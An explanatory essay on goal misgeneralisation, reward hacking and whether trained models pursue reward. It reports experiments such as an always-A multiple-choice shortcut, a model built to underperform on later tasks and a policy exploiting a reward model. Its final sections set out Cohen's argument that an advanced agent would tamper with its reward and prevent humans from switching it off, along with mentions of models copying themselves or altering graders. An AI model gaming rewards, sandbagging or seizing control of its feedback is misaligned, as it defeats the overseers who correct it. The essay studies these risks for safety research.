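In the coin game, suppose the mixture starts with weight 0.3 on running to the end, 0.1 on going to the coin and 0.6 on wandering aimlessly. The first two policies earn 10 and the third earns nothing, so the average reward is 4. The logits change at rates of 1.8, 0.6 and −2.4, and after one update with a step size of 0.1 the weights are about 0.38, 0.11 and 0.50. Both successful policies gain weight, but the ratio of the first to the second rises from 3 to about 3.4. A real network is not a mixture of fixed policies,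 so the calculation only illustrates how equal rewards can have unequal effects.

Barzdukas and colleagues also built a language model to behave like such a mixture. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to answer as either of two characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions correctly if they were labelled A and refused if they were labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on these questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent, while accuracy on the same kind of question labelled B fell from 40 per cent to zero. The rewards had selected for Alice's behaviour, including her refusal to answer questions labelled B. The experiment shows that correct rewards can do this to a model, but because the two characters were trained in deliberately, it leaves open whether ordinary models contain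 anything like them.

A model can learn a different goal even if pursuing it earns slightly less reward in training than pursuing the intended one. In a grid game from Shah and colleagues, apples give a reward of 1, colliding with a monster gives −1, and shields give no reward but destroy monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around and learned to collect shields. In 200-step episodes, they kept favouring shields over apples after the monsters were gone. Their training rewards did contain the information that only apples give positive reward, but ignoring it reduced their total reward very little over 25 steps.

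Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Their result uses rewards scaled to between 0 and 1, and a level is "distinguishing" if pursuing the correlate there can lose a lot of true reward. If the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training, some policy counts as a success in training and then fully pursues the correlate in deployment. In the 2 per cent row of the table, the end-of-level policy falls short by 0.2 out of 10, or 0.02 after scaling, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible score could still produce that policy.

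It is hard to predict which goal a network will favour. Langosco and colleagues expected networks to learn a correlate of the intended goal when it is simpler or occurs more often, as keys do compared with opened chests. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find objects such as a red cross in a maze, then offered them pairs of other objects. The agents' choices tended to depend more on shape than colour. The yellow gem experiment found the opposite with networks of the same broad type, so neither preference can be assumed in general. Training history also mattered. Agents trained on one object and then on another kept valuing features of the first, and if the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued the second object's new features much less.

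### The coin test in a language model

The coin is still the standard example, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a close equivalent for language models. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 of them. In one version, the correct option was always A. Every answer was rewarded correctly, but a model could earn the same reward by solving the problems or by always choosing A.

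They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, chose A 99 per cent of the time and scored about 26 per cent, roughly what guessing would give. The same model trained on shuffled options scored about 67 per cent. Larger Qwen models mostly avoided the shortcut, but Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta, did not, so size alone doesn't explain which models use it. The training schedule may have encouraged the shortcut, because its first stage asked for only a letter and left no room for working out the answer.

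Some of the models could still do the mathematics. In one reply, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model worked out that one juice box costs $2 more than another, which was option D, and then answered A. A second language model, used as a judge, classified 66 per cent of this model's replies as having reasoning that supported the right answer but choosing a wrong one. A stricter check, based only on whether the right final number appeared in the reasoning, gave a figure of 19 per cent.

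The habit of choosing A also spread to other subjects. On 50 general exam questions, the smaller Qwen model chose A 72 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 24 to 32 per cent after training on shuffled options. When asked to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work, it picked killing in 84 per cent of samples when that was option A and in none when it was option B.

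### Is the "goal" only an observer's description?

One objection is that none of these models has a goal. An observer who sees an agent run right may say that it "wants" to reach the end of the level, but the network may contain only reflexes. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, in that it keeps water in the bottle, yet it has no goal.

Shah and colleagues accept part of this. Their definition doesn't require a system to represent a goal internally or to want to achieve it. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", under which it is reasonable to describe a system in terms of goals when its behaviour fits the description. Such a description is useful if it predicts something new. "Move right" and "go to the wall" fitted all of CoinRun's ordinary levels equally well, but the agent's behaviour at the permeable wall distinguished between them.

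Brown and Young tested this on a larger scale. Training had never required their agents to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects. For each of 108 agents, they gave every object a single score and fitted the scores to three quarters of the object pairs. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Unrelated reflexes would be unlikely to produce such consistent preferences.

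This supports using goals to predict the agents' behaviour, but it doesn't show that the agents search through plans for ones that achieve a goal. Langosco and colleagues say their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, so inner alignment in the strict sense may not apply to any of these cases. The word "goal" also fits some cases better than others. Reaching the end of a level takes different moves every time, but choosing A always takes the same one, so "habit" seems a better word for that. The practical concern remains either way, because a capable agent that pursues the wrong thing can do worse than a broken one. The agent that followed a misleading partner accumulated losses, whereas one that had got stuck would have scored around zero.

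### How far do the remedies work?

The obvious remedy is to include training situations where the two goals require different actions. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Mazes required more variation. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region in the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

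Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how much variety ordinary training needs in three similar small maze games. In two of them, one with cheese usually in a corner and one with keys and chests, agents misgeneralised until about 10 per cent of the training levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. In the third, where the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1 per cent was enough. So the 2 per cent figure from CoinRun does not carry over to other tasks.

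Their remedy is to find the levels that reveal the wrong goal automatically, through minimax regret training. A policy's regret is how much less reward it gets than the best possible policy, and this training looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest. The end-of-level policy has a regret of 10 wherever the coin has moved and 0 everywhere else. An adversary that picks the levels with the most regret would therefore train it only on levels with moved coins, which takes it from the 2 per cent row of the table to the bottom row.

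They prove that this works if training succeeds. In their basic setting, the policy can see which level it is in, so some policy acts optimally in every level and has no regret. Any policy within ε of that ideal has at most ε regret in any levels the adversary chooses, and therefore at most ε in any mixture of those levels in deployment.

Real adversaries are weaker. One method stored high-regret levels and replayed them, and another also made small random edits to them. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, both worked when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10 per cent. Given exact regret values, the editing method worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. But computing exact values requires a program that can already solve each level. When the editing method had to estimate the best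 possible reward from the agent's own past scores, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game, because the agent seldom scored well enough on distinguishing levels to show what was possible. If distinguishing levels never occur on their own, an adversary can use them only by creating them through edits.

The proof also assumes that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing levels, which are rare and unusual by definition. A grader is most likely to make mistakes on levels like these.

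Retraining a model after the fault appears gives mixed results. Mishra and colleagues gave their models 200 further training steps with shuffled answer options. Some recovered, but in two of its training runs the smaller Qwen model still chose A on about 84 per cent of the general exam questions. Barzdukas and colleagues constructed a model in which corrections do not carry over to later years. After training on tasks marked 2025, it improved on those but still underperformed on tasks marked 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its work on 2027 tasks.

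There is less evidence about language-model agents that carry out long tasks. Developers can score each step of an agent's work as well as the outcome, which helps catch errors early. According to the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for this benefit comes mainly from mathematical reasoning and does not show that step-by-step scoring detects an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

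Another suggestion is to keep several models that all fit the training data and ask a person whenever the models disagree. Shah and colleagues warn that this may be too cautious to be useful if all the models must agree.

The harder problem is knowing what to vary in training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. The user always met her friends in restaurants, so the goals "book what she prefers" and "book a restaurant" both fitted all her feedback. The assistant's developers could have separated the two goals with a few examples of video calls, but only if they had thought to include them. Any feature of the world that stays the same throughout training can hide such a difference, and an adversary that searches for regret can search only the situations its simulator can produce.

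## Would a reward that is right in every possible situation close the gap?

The reward in CoinRun was correct wherever the coin might be, including places it never was in training, but the agents still learned to run to the end of the level. Richard Ngo gave the general reason in his 2020 essay series *AGI safety from first principles*, which is that the objective affects the model only through the samples drawn from it. If two reward functions give the same score to every episode of a training run but disagree about everything else, the run produces exactly the same model under both, given the same random choices, so which of them is correct elsewhere makes no difference to the model.

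For a model to end up doing what a perfect reward favours in every situation, six things would have to be true of its training:

- Training visits every situation that matters.
- The model tries the actions that matter in those situations.
- Training reaches the best policy and does not stop at a good one.
- The network can represent the best policy.
- The order of training leaves no trace in the result.
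- Developers can afford to compute the perfect reward on every episode.

### Situations that training never reaches

Suppose a situation that separates the intended goal from a correlate of reward comes up with probability p in each episode. If the episodes are independent, the probability that training misses it in all n of them is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

With p at one in a million and n at one million, this is about 37 per cent. It falls to 5 per cent at about three million episodes and to 1 per cent at about 4.6 million.

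There may be many such situations. If there are 100, each with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in an episode and independent of the others, a run of a million episodes misses about 37 on average. The chance that it includes all 100 is about 1 in 10^20. These situations can still come up often in use, because people use the model so much. A model that answers 100 million requests a day would encounter a one-in-a-million situation about 100 times a day. Other situations, such as a conversation about next year's news, have no chance of appearing in training, so extra episodes don't help with them.

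A model may still handle a situation well if it never came up in training, because new situations often resemble old ones. The calculation gives only the probability that the reward for that situation had no effect on the model. Even if the situation came up once, its reward may have had little effect, since that is one episode in a million.

### Actions that the model never tries

Even when training reaches a rare situation, the grader scores only what the model did there. Suppose the situation comes up once in a million episodes, and the model takes the intended action there 1 per cent of the time. Each episode then has a one in 100 million chance of rewarding that action, and a run of a million episodes has a 99 per cent chance of never rewarding it. A low score for the wrong action can also teach the model something, but not when every attempt at the prompt gets the same low score.

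It might seem that the problem is only one of sampling, and that an algorithm which somehow used the whole reward function would escape it. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse such an algorithm. They assume exact gradients, which average over everything the current policy might do, and a table with one logit for each action in each situation. The logit of action a in situation s then changes in proportion to

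d(s) × π(a | s) × A(s, a)

Here d(s) is roughly the share of time the policy spends in situation s, and π(a | s) is the probability it takes action a there. The advantage, A(s, a), is how much more reward the action leads to than the policy's average from that situation. A correct reward function makes the advantages correct, but the current policy still determines how much each one counts.

For example, suppose an action has an advantage of 10 in a situation that takes up a thousandth of the policy's time, and the policy takes that action one time in a thousand when the situation arises. The product of these three numbers is 0.00001. Another action has an advantage of 0.1, but the policy spends a tenth of its time in that situation and takes the action half the time. The product is then 0.005, which is 500 times larger, although the first action matters 100 times more each time the choice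 comes up.

Agarwal and colleagues also describe an extreme case, a corridor of H + 2 states with four actions in each. Only one action in each state leads onward, and the only reward is at the far end. They prove that if a policy chooses the onward action less than a quarter of the time, then in a long enough corridor the gradient is no larger than (1/3)^(H/4). With H at 600, that is less than 10^−71, which could easily be lost among rounding errors in a computer's ordinary arithmetic. The gradient is this small even though the policy is still far from the best one and the reward is correct at every point of the corridor. Algorithms designed to explore small environments systematically can solve the corridor in a manageable number of steps, so the weakness lies in policy gradients rather than in the task.

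Language models have an advantage because pretraining gives them a reasonable starting policy, but exploration still limits them. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026), a paper on training language models with program-checked rewards, states that a policy can improve only on attempts it has already sampled. That is slightly too strong, since updates also change replies the model has never tried, though the reward provides no check on those changes.

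### Stopping short of the best policy

Training can also settle on a policy that earns a good reward and never find one that earns more. Suppose one action earns 9 and another earns 10. When the policy takes each half the time, the better action's probability times its advantage, as in the formula above, is 0.25. When the policy takes the worse action 99.9 per cent of the time, the product is about 0.001, so training strengthens the better action about 250 times more slowly. In a sampled run, the model might not take the better action at all before training ends.

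According to *EEPO* (2025), too little exploration can also make language models trained with program-checked rewards converge early on a narrow set of solutions. The paper's remedy is to make the model temporarily unlearn the replies it has just sampled, so that its next attempts at the problem are different. Without a reliable remedy, even training with a perfect reward may not produce the policy that is best under it.

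The network may also be unable to represent the best policy. Suppose the office robot's camera is too coarse to tell a sweet wrapper from a small phone. The perfect reward gives 1 point for binning a wrapper and takes away 5 for binning a phone, and nine in ten of these objects are wrappers. Binning all of them earns an average of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 points per object, and leaving them all earns nothing. The best policy available to the robot therefore throws away phones, even though the reward correctly penalises this every time. Agarwal and colleagues point out that with a restricted class of policies, the most one can hope for is to do as well as the best policy in the class. A larger network or a better camera helps only if the missing information is available.

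The order of training matters too. In a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner suggests that networks learn most easily by building on concepts they already have. A person who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can learn to run from large furry animals in general, while someone with other habits might learn something else. Brown and Young observed a similar effect in their maze agents, which kept valuing features of the first object they had trained on. A perfect reward doesn't necessarily remove these effects of earlier training, because the updates stop once a model earns full reward on every attempt.

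### When the perfect reward costs too much

Correct scores are much harder to get for some tasks than for others. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends grading with a program wherever possible, because a program gives the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run. But a program usually can't grade open-ended helpfulness. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) notes that exact reference answers may be unavailable or insufficient, and proposes learned verification instead.

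Suppose the perfect reward for medical advice is the verdict of a panel of experts, and each verdict costs $100. Scoring a million episodes this way would cost $100 million. The developers could instead buy 10,000 verdicts for $1 million, train a reward model to predict them, and use it to score the million episodes.

This brings error back. Suppose the reward model correctly gives good replies an 8, but one in every 1,000 of the starting policy's replies is a worthless one that it scores 10 and the panel scores 0. If it scores the rest correctly, its average error on these replies is only 0.01, and a test before training would show it to be 99.9 per cent accurate. But training favours whatever scores highest. A policy that wrote only the worthless kind of reply would earn 10 each time from the reward model and 0 from the panel, so the average error on its replies would be 10. *What Broke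 & Why* describes a learned reward model as an approximation in which the policy can find holes.

The developers in this example know what the right reward is but cannot afford it. The failure can occur even when the model pursues its training reward, and a model that faithfully maximised the reward model's score would do worst of all.

Developers have several ways to limit the damage. They can keep collecting expert verdicts on the policy's latest replies and retrain the reward model as they go. They can penalise the policy for drifting from the starting model, though this also discourages good replies that the starting model would not have written. They can also train several reward models and use the lowest score, which helps unless all of them share the same mistake. Retraining the reward model works well against tricks that the policy finds by chance, because the panel sees the early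 cases. It is weaker against a model that can plan, which might work out a high-scoring action that neither it nor the panel has encountered. If that action does serious harm, retraining can correct the score only after the harm is done.

The developers could make every reward correct by dropping the reward model and training on only the 10,000 episodes that the panel scored, but the chance of missing a one-in-a-million situation would then rise from 37 to 99 per cent. When correct rewards are expensive, developers with a fixed budget have to choose between getting every reward right and training on more episodes.

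### What the convergence theorems prove

Some theorems do guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the best policy, and they are the main reason for thinking that a correct reward should be enough. The simplest concerns value iteration, which keeps a table with an estimate V(s) of the total future reward available from each state s. It repeatedly replaces every estimate by

V(s) ← max over a of Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · (R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′))

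P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, R is the reward for that step, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Each pass carries information about a distant reward one step further back.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) gives the standard proof that this works. Whatever the starting estimates, each pass multiplies the largest error in the table by γ or less. With γ at 0.9, an initial error of 100 falls to at most about 0.5 after 50 passes. Choosing the action with the highest estimated value in each state then gives an optimal policy. A reward that is right everywhere helps in this method because the algorithm uses the reward for every state and action. It can do so only because there are finitely many states and actions and someone has supplied the reward function and all the probabilities P.

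Q-learning does without the probabilities. Watkins introduced it in 1989, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts. Its table holds an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state, and after each step the algorithm changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (R + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The update assumes that the agent will act optimally from the next state on, whatever it actually does. An agent can therefore act completely at random and still learn the optimal policy.

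As Ding states the theorem, the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 if four conditions hold. The states and actions are finite in number, the rewards are bounded, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes α for each entry must also shrink, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) notes that an infinite sum of steps already requires infinitely many visits.

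Infinitely many visits are impossible if some actions cannot be undone. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) gives a version of the theorem that explicitly assumes the agent can always get from any state and action to any other. A robot that falls down a stairwell and cannot climb out violates this assumption, although in a simulator a developer can restart it at the top.

Language models mostly train with policy gradients, and Agarwal and colleagues prove a similar result for this method. They show that the policy's value approaches the best possible in every state if the gradients are exact, the steps are small enough, and each action in each state has its own logit. They also assume that every episode has some chance of starting in any given state, and they leave open whether the result holds without that assumption. The proof therefore assumes coverage again, and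 it assumes a table in which changing one entry doesn't affect the others, unlike in a neural network.

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that real agents fall far short of such conditions. He imagines extremely rewarding drugs on the other side of the world. Value iteration would pass their high value back through each step leading to them, until the agent set off to get them. People can decline to try drugs, so their learning evidently doesn't work like this. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so a capable one will not explore that way. Turner concludes that the theorems do not apply "even in spirit".

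He is right that they offer no guarantee here. A reply of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^4,699 forms, and no training run will sample each of them once, let alone infinitely often. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so the result may still hold when they are broken. Reinforcement learning has produced extremely strong players of games with too many positions for any program to visit. The point about self-destruction is also weaker in training than in life, because an agent that wrecks a simulated office can start again.

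The drugs example is also limited because a model that has learned enough about the world to plan could predict that an untried action would earn reward. Value iteration finds the drugs without trying them because it has a complete map of the world. Turner later added a note restricting the essay to "model-free" policy-gradient methods, which do not explicitly build or use such a map. A large network might still learn something like a map internally, and then never having tried an action would not be enough to keep the model from choosing it. Whether the model would choose it depends on what it has learned to pursue, which the convergence theorems do not cover.

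Even if every condition held, the theorems would determine only what the policy does, not why, so several motivations could still score equally well under a perfect reward. The motivation would hardly matter if the policy were optimal in every situation, but real policies make mistakes, and what a model is aiming at affects which ones it makes.

### Correcting errors after deployment

The discussion so far has assumed that training ends before the model meets anything new. In *Low-stakes alignment*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers what happens if training continues. He calls a situation low-stakes if any small set of decisions matters little, so that people care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When circumstances change, the model may do badly for a while, but the correct reward penalises its mistakes and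 further training removes them. Developers would not need to anticipate every difficult case, because they could train on the cases that arise.

Christiano makes this precise for a model that takes T decisions in sequence. Let U_t(y) be the expected value of the future if the model outputs y at step t and every decision after that is an aligned one. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can change this value, and let k be the number of decisions before training catches up with the latest data. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned model, within a constant multiple of

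ρ · k · √T

The total loss is the sum of the losses from each decision. Suppose aligned decisions throughout would be worth 100. The model's first decision lowers the value still achievable to 99, its second changes nothing, and its third lowers it to 97. The total loss is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. So if the grader can compute U_t exactly, reinforcement learning on one decision at a time directly trains the model to reduce the total loss.

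The bound on total loss grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so its average per decision shrinks. With ρ at 1 and k at 10, and ignoring the constant, the bound is 1,000 for 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision. For a million decisions it is 10,000, or 0.01 per decision.

This answers most of the listed assumptions well. Training need not cover every situation in advance, and a wrong goal left by early training matters less, because each mistake it causes becomes a reason to change the model. A reward that scored every step correctly would also deal with harm that builds up gradually. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that big changes take thousands of small steps, and points out that things could still go badly wrong if people did not understand what each step was doing.

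The argument has gaps even when the stakes are low. Mathematicians can prove the √T bound for convex loss functions, which are bowl-shaped, so moving downhill always leads towards the lowest value. But the loss functions of neural networks are not convex. Christiano replies that training difficulties limit aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training could find. He expects a similar bound on that comparison, and he found the experiments he knew of broadly consistent with it. However, a model could match the best one that training could find and still do worse than the people whose work it took over.

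The bound could also fail for a model like the one Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built so that training on one year's tasks would not improve its performance on the next year's. Such a model would underperform every January until it was retrained on the new tasks. Each lapse might be tolerable, but the average loss would not shrink over the years.

The grader also needs to know every later consequence of a decision, because U_t includes them all. Christiano accepts that nobody can compute U_t, partly because some consequences take years to appear. He would settle for a model that does as well as an aligned one in expectation, given what is known at the time.

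The argument is not meant to cover actions that cannot be undone. Suppose a coding agent deletes the only copy of a company's customer records. The perfect reward gives this a very low score, and the next update makes the agent less likely to do it again, but the records are gone. In the formula, ρ becomes enormous, so the bound offers no protection. If one decision can lose a million units, the bound for a million decisions with k at 10 allows an average loss of 10,000 units per decision.

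Some actions also prevent correction. A model that copied itself to a computer outside its developers' control, or that altered the grader, would end the retraining that the argument relies on. Christiano's definition of low stakes requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or take control of resources from people. He divides the alignment problem roughly into low stakes and catastrophes, and says he does not know how to state the part about catastrophes precisely.

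Developers can make the argument apply to more decisions by using backups, spending limits and human approval to limit the harm one decision can do, and by retraining more often, which reduces k. For the other decisions, the model has to behave well the first time. Developers can simulate disasters in training, where a correct reward can penalise them safely, but this works only if the simulations include the situation that eventually occurs and the model treats the real one the same way.

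## Why might a model value what was rewarded and not the reward itself?

A capable model could learn how its training works, including that some actions would raise its score without doing any useful work. In 2022, Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that such a model would generally not care much about the score. But Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would have reason to take control of the score. They disagree in large part because they have different learning algorithms in mind.

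### What Turner claimed

Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that earns a lot of reward and reliably chooses the reward over the task when it can have only one. Suppose a trainer gives the office robot points by pressing a button each time a piece of rubbish goes into the bin. A reward optimizer would rather press the button itself and leave the rubbish on the floor than fill the bin with the button disconnected. The definition concerns only choices, so a robot could qualify without any explicit representation of reward inside its network.

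Turner's first claim is that deep reinforcement learning agents "will not come to intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal". An agent might still seek reward as a means to something else. Turner also expects generally intelligent agents to develop some secondary interest in reward for its own sake, but he denies that it will be their main goal. He held the opposite view throughout his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory.

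Turner also claims that reward is an instruction to the training algorithm about what to strengthen and how much, not a statement of goals. Many practitioners, he writes, treat a reward of 1 for a tidy room as a measure of how good a tidy room is. The arithmetic of policy gradients supports Turner's view. With a baseline, a reward of 1 strengthens a reply if the model's other attempts earned 0 and does nothing if they all earned 1, although the reply is equally good in both cases. Developers also sometimes add points for intermediate steps to speed up learning, which is called reward shaping. They might give the robot 0.1 for approaching a wrapper even though nobody values the approach itself.

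Developers can still choose the reward numbers to express a preference, and Bowling and colleagues proved when that is possible. But under Turner's second claim, developers can't assume that the updates give the network that preference. The two claims are also independent. If a training run produced a robot whose main goal was the button, the first claim would be false for that robot, but the reward would still have worked by strengthening computations.

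Turner credits an earlier essay, *Utility ≠ Reward*, with pointing out that reward optimises an agent without the agent necessarily optimising for reward. He goes further, denying that reward is a kind of utility and doubting that trained agents will strongly optimise any reward signal, even one different from the original. Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, published five months after Turner's essay, makes the same basic point with the dog-breeding comparison. In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO.

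### The rubbish and the button

In Turner's button example, the robot's network is mostly processing the rubbish while the robot puts it away. One part recognises a wrapper near the centre of the camera image, and another sets off the arm movement that picks it up. When the trainer presses the button, the update strengthens these computations. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates, so it could press the button itself. Turner questions why it would, since training has never strengthened a computation that picks actions because they lead to button presses, and knowing what the button does is not a motive for pressing it. He suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" makes it sound like something any agent would enjoy.

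A small calculation shows what this argument needs. Suppose the robot gives each action a logit by adding two weights. It adds w_rubbish if it predicts that the action will put rubbish in the bin, and w_button if it predicts that the action will get the button pressed. In training it chooses between binning a wrapper, which earns 1, and wandering off, which earns 0. After each action, the policy gradient changes each weight by

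step size × reward × (x − average x)

Here x is 1 if the robot makes that prediction about the action it took and 0 otherwise. The average covers all the actions it might have taken. Both weights start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. With a step size of 1, binning a wrapper raises w_rubbish by 0.5. If the robot has no concept of the button, x for the button is always 0, so w_button stays at 0.

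Suppose training continues until w_rubbish reaches 4, so that the robot bins the wrapper 98 per cent of the time. If it then faces Turner's choice between pressing the button with no rubbish and binning rubbish with the button disconnected, it still bins the rubbish 98 per cent of the time. But if the robot had predicted button presses from the start, the two weights would have received identical updates and both would now be 2. It would have behaved the same way in training, but it would press the button half the time when given Turner's choice.

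So the argument works only if predictions about reward are absent, or at least rare, when the reward arrives. Turner defends it by comparing the reward to the walls of a blue room where a robot trains. He says nobody expects the robot to learn to put rubbish away so that the walls will be blue, and he sees no reason to expect it to do so for the reward. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the walls are blue whatever the robot does, so x equals its average and the weight on blue walls doesn't change. The button press, however, comes only with success, so it correlates perfectly with reward.

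Turner acknowledges that if training covers many tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, thoughts about reward could be useful in all of them, while thoughts about mazes help only with mazes. In the toy model, a batch with one success on each of ten new tasks would initially change a shared reward weight ten times as much as the weight for any single task. He replies that training still just as strongly favours agents that do the rewarded activities, and that an interest in reward is only one of the motives that would lead agents to do them.

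Turner originally wrote in his essay that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he corrected this, because it is not true in general, to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. A gradient can create new connections as well as strengthen old ones. Turner allows that a prediction of reward might drive no action at first, and that an update could then connect it to the movement that earned the reward. He thinks this is one of many directions an update could take, and that the easiest route to a reward optimizer starts with an agent that already acts for reward.

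A second argument applies once the robot has a goal and can foresee its own training. If it cares about clearing rubbish, it can predict that pressing the button would train it to keep pressing and leave rubbish on the floor. It would then decline to press, as a person who cares about their family might refuse an addictive drug. The argument holds only if the robot predicts its updates correctly and cares about rubbish in the future as well as now. Even then, the button isn't necessarily safe. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, points out that the robot might seize it to stop anyone from changing its goals.

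A less capable robot might bump into the button, get a point, and become more likely to bump into it again. Turner would respond by keeping the button away until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do. That is reasonable advice, but it makes his prediction depend partly on how developers set up the training.

The evidence from people is unclear. Turner notes that most people care about friends or dogs and would not trade them for direct stimulation of the brain's reward system. But in a footnote he guesses that most people, unless they were really hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. That choice looks like optimizing for reward. He adds that he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's learning signals, so people who choose the pleasure may not be optimizing for reward.

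### The case that capable agents aim at the reward process

Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes, and find that it can never distinguish the message from what the message refers to. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, Cohen explains the idea with a magic box. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward.

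Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen so far. Its reward may equal the number on the box, or it may equal the number the camera sees. The agent can find out by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, so the agent should conclude that its reward depends on what the camera sees. Its best plan is to control what the camera sees, regardless of what happens to the world.

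The box is a perfectly correct grader, so this argument applies even when the scoring is correct. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that developers could avoid the problem by writing the reward more carefully, when any reward still has to reach the agent through some physical device.

In the interview, Cohen sets out five assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
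2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and runs a test when the answer is worth more than the test costs.
3. It doesn't start out thinking that the hypothesis about the camera is vastly less plausible than the one about the box.
4. Tests are cheap.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it secure control of its reward.

He supports the first with the example of an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to work out within a few attempts what earns points in each game, then spend the rest earning them. He thinks many difficult and valuable jobs are like this.

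The office robot illustrates how the next three assumptions work together. Suppose it has 1,000 time steps left and earns an average of 0.1 points a step by binning rubbish, but could earn 1 point a step if pressing the button works. Trying the button once takes one step, which would otherwise earn 0.1 points on average. If the button works, the robot can earn about 900 points more than it would by binning rubbish. The test is worthwhile if the robot assigns the button more than about a 1 in 9,000 chance of working. With only five steps left, that chance would have to be more than about 1 in 46.

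Cohen accepts that the third assumption fails for a chess program. "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler hypothesis than one involving planet Earth and a computer simulating the game, so a rational agent would not waste moves on testing the second. But an agent that already has to understand cameras and computers for its work can represent the second kind of hypothesis with little added complexity. Developers might try to rule it out by marking the paper test as a false reading, say with a button that cancels the reward. The agent could then suppose that its reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses that button.

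The fifth assumption leads to the most alarming conclusion, which is that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival, as Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. If the agent only fooled the camera, people would notice and switch it off, so it would first need to make sure that nobody could. It would also have no natural stopping point. Even if it was almost certain of full reward for the next million years, cutting the chance of failure from one in a million to one in ten million would still be an improvement.

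Cohen has looked for agent designs that make one of the assumptions false. A pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst outcome that any plausible model of the world predicts, so it avoids trying new things, which makes the second assumption false. Another agent pursues only the reward it receives while it and its human operator are sealed in a room together, which is supposed to make the fifth assumption false.

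All five assumptions concern what the agent believes and can do. The argument also depends on an unlisted premise, that the agent chooses actions to maximise reward, which Turner disputes for networks trained by policy gradients. Cohen expects the premise to hold for advanced policies because he thinks they must work out what they are supposed to achieve in unfamiliar tasks while doing them, which requires something like forming and testing hypotheses about their goal. A policy that stuck to an old correlate of reward would be less capable. For example, a sensible CoinRun agent that reached the end of a level and got no reward would revise its hypothesis about its goal.

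The CoinRun agent never saw its reward, though, so it had no evidence that could lead it to change its goal. Cohen acknowledges this but replies that agents without access to reward in deployment will be of limited use for some purposes. That may be right, but a deployed model can also learn what to do from a user's instructions. Cohen says that a chatbot which learns from remarks like "perfect, that's great" would aim to hear such remarks, and so might interfere with what its microphone picks up. He counts this as reward maximisation with a strong bias about what reward is. This use of "reward" is broader than Turner's, because a user's praise need not be the number that updates the network.

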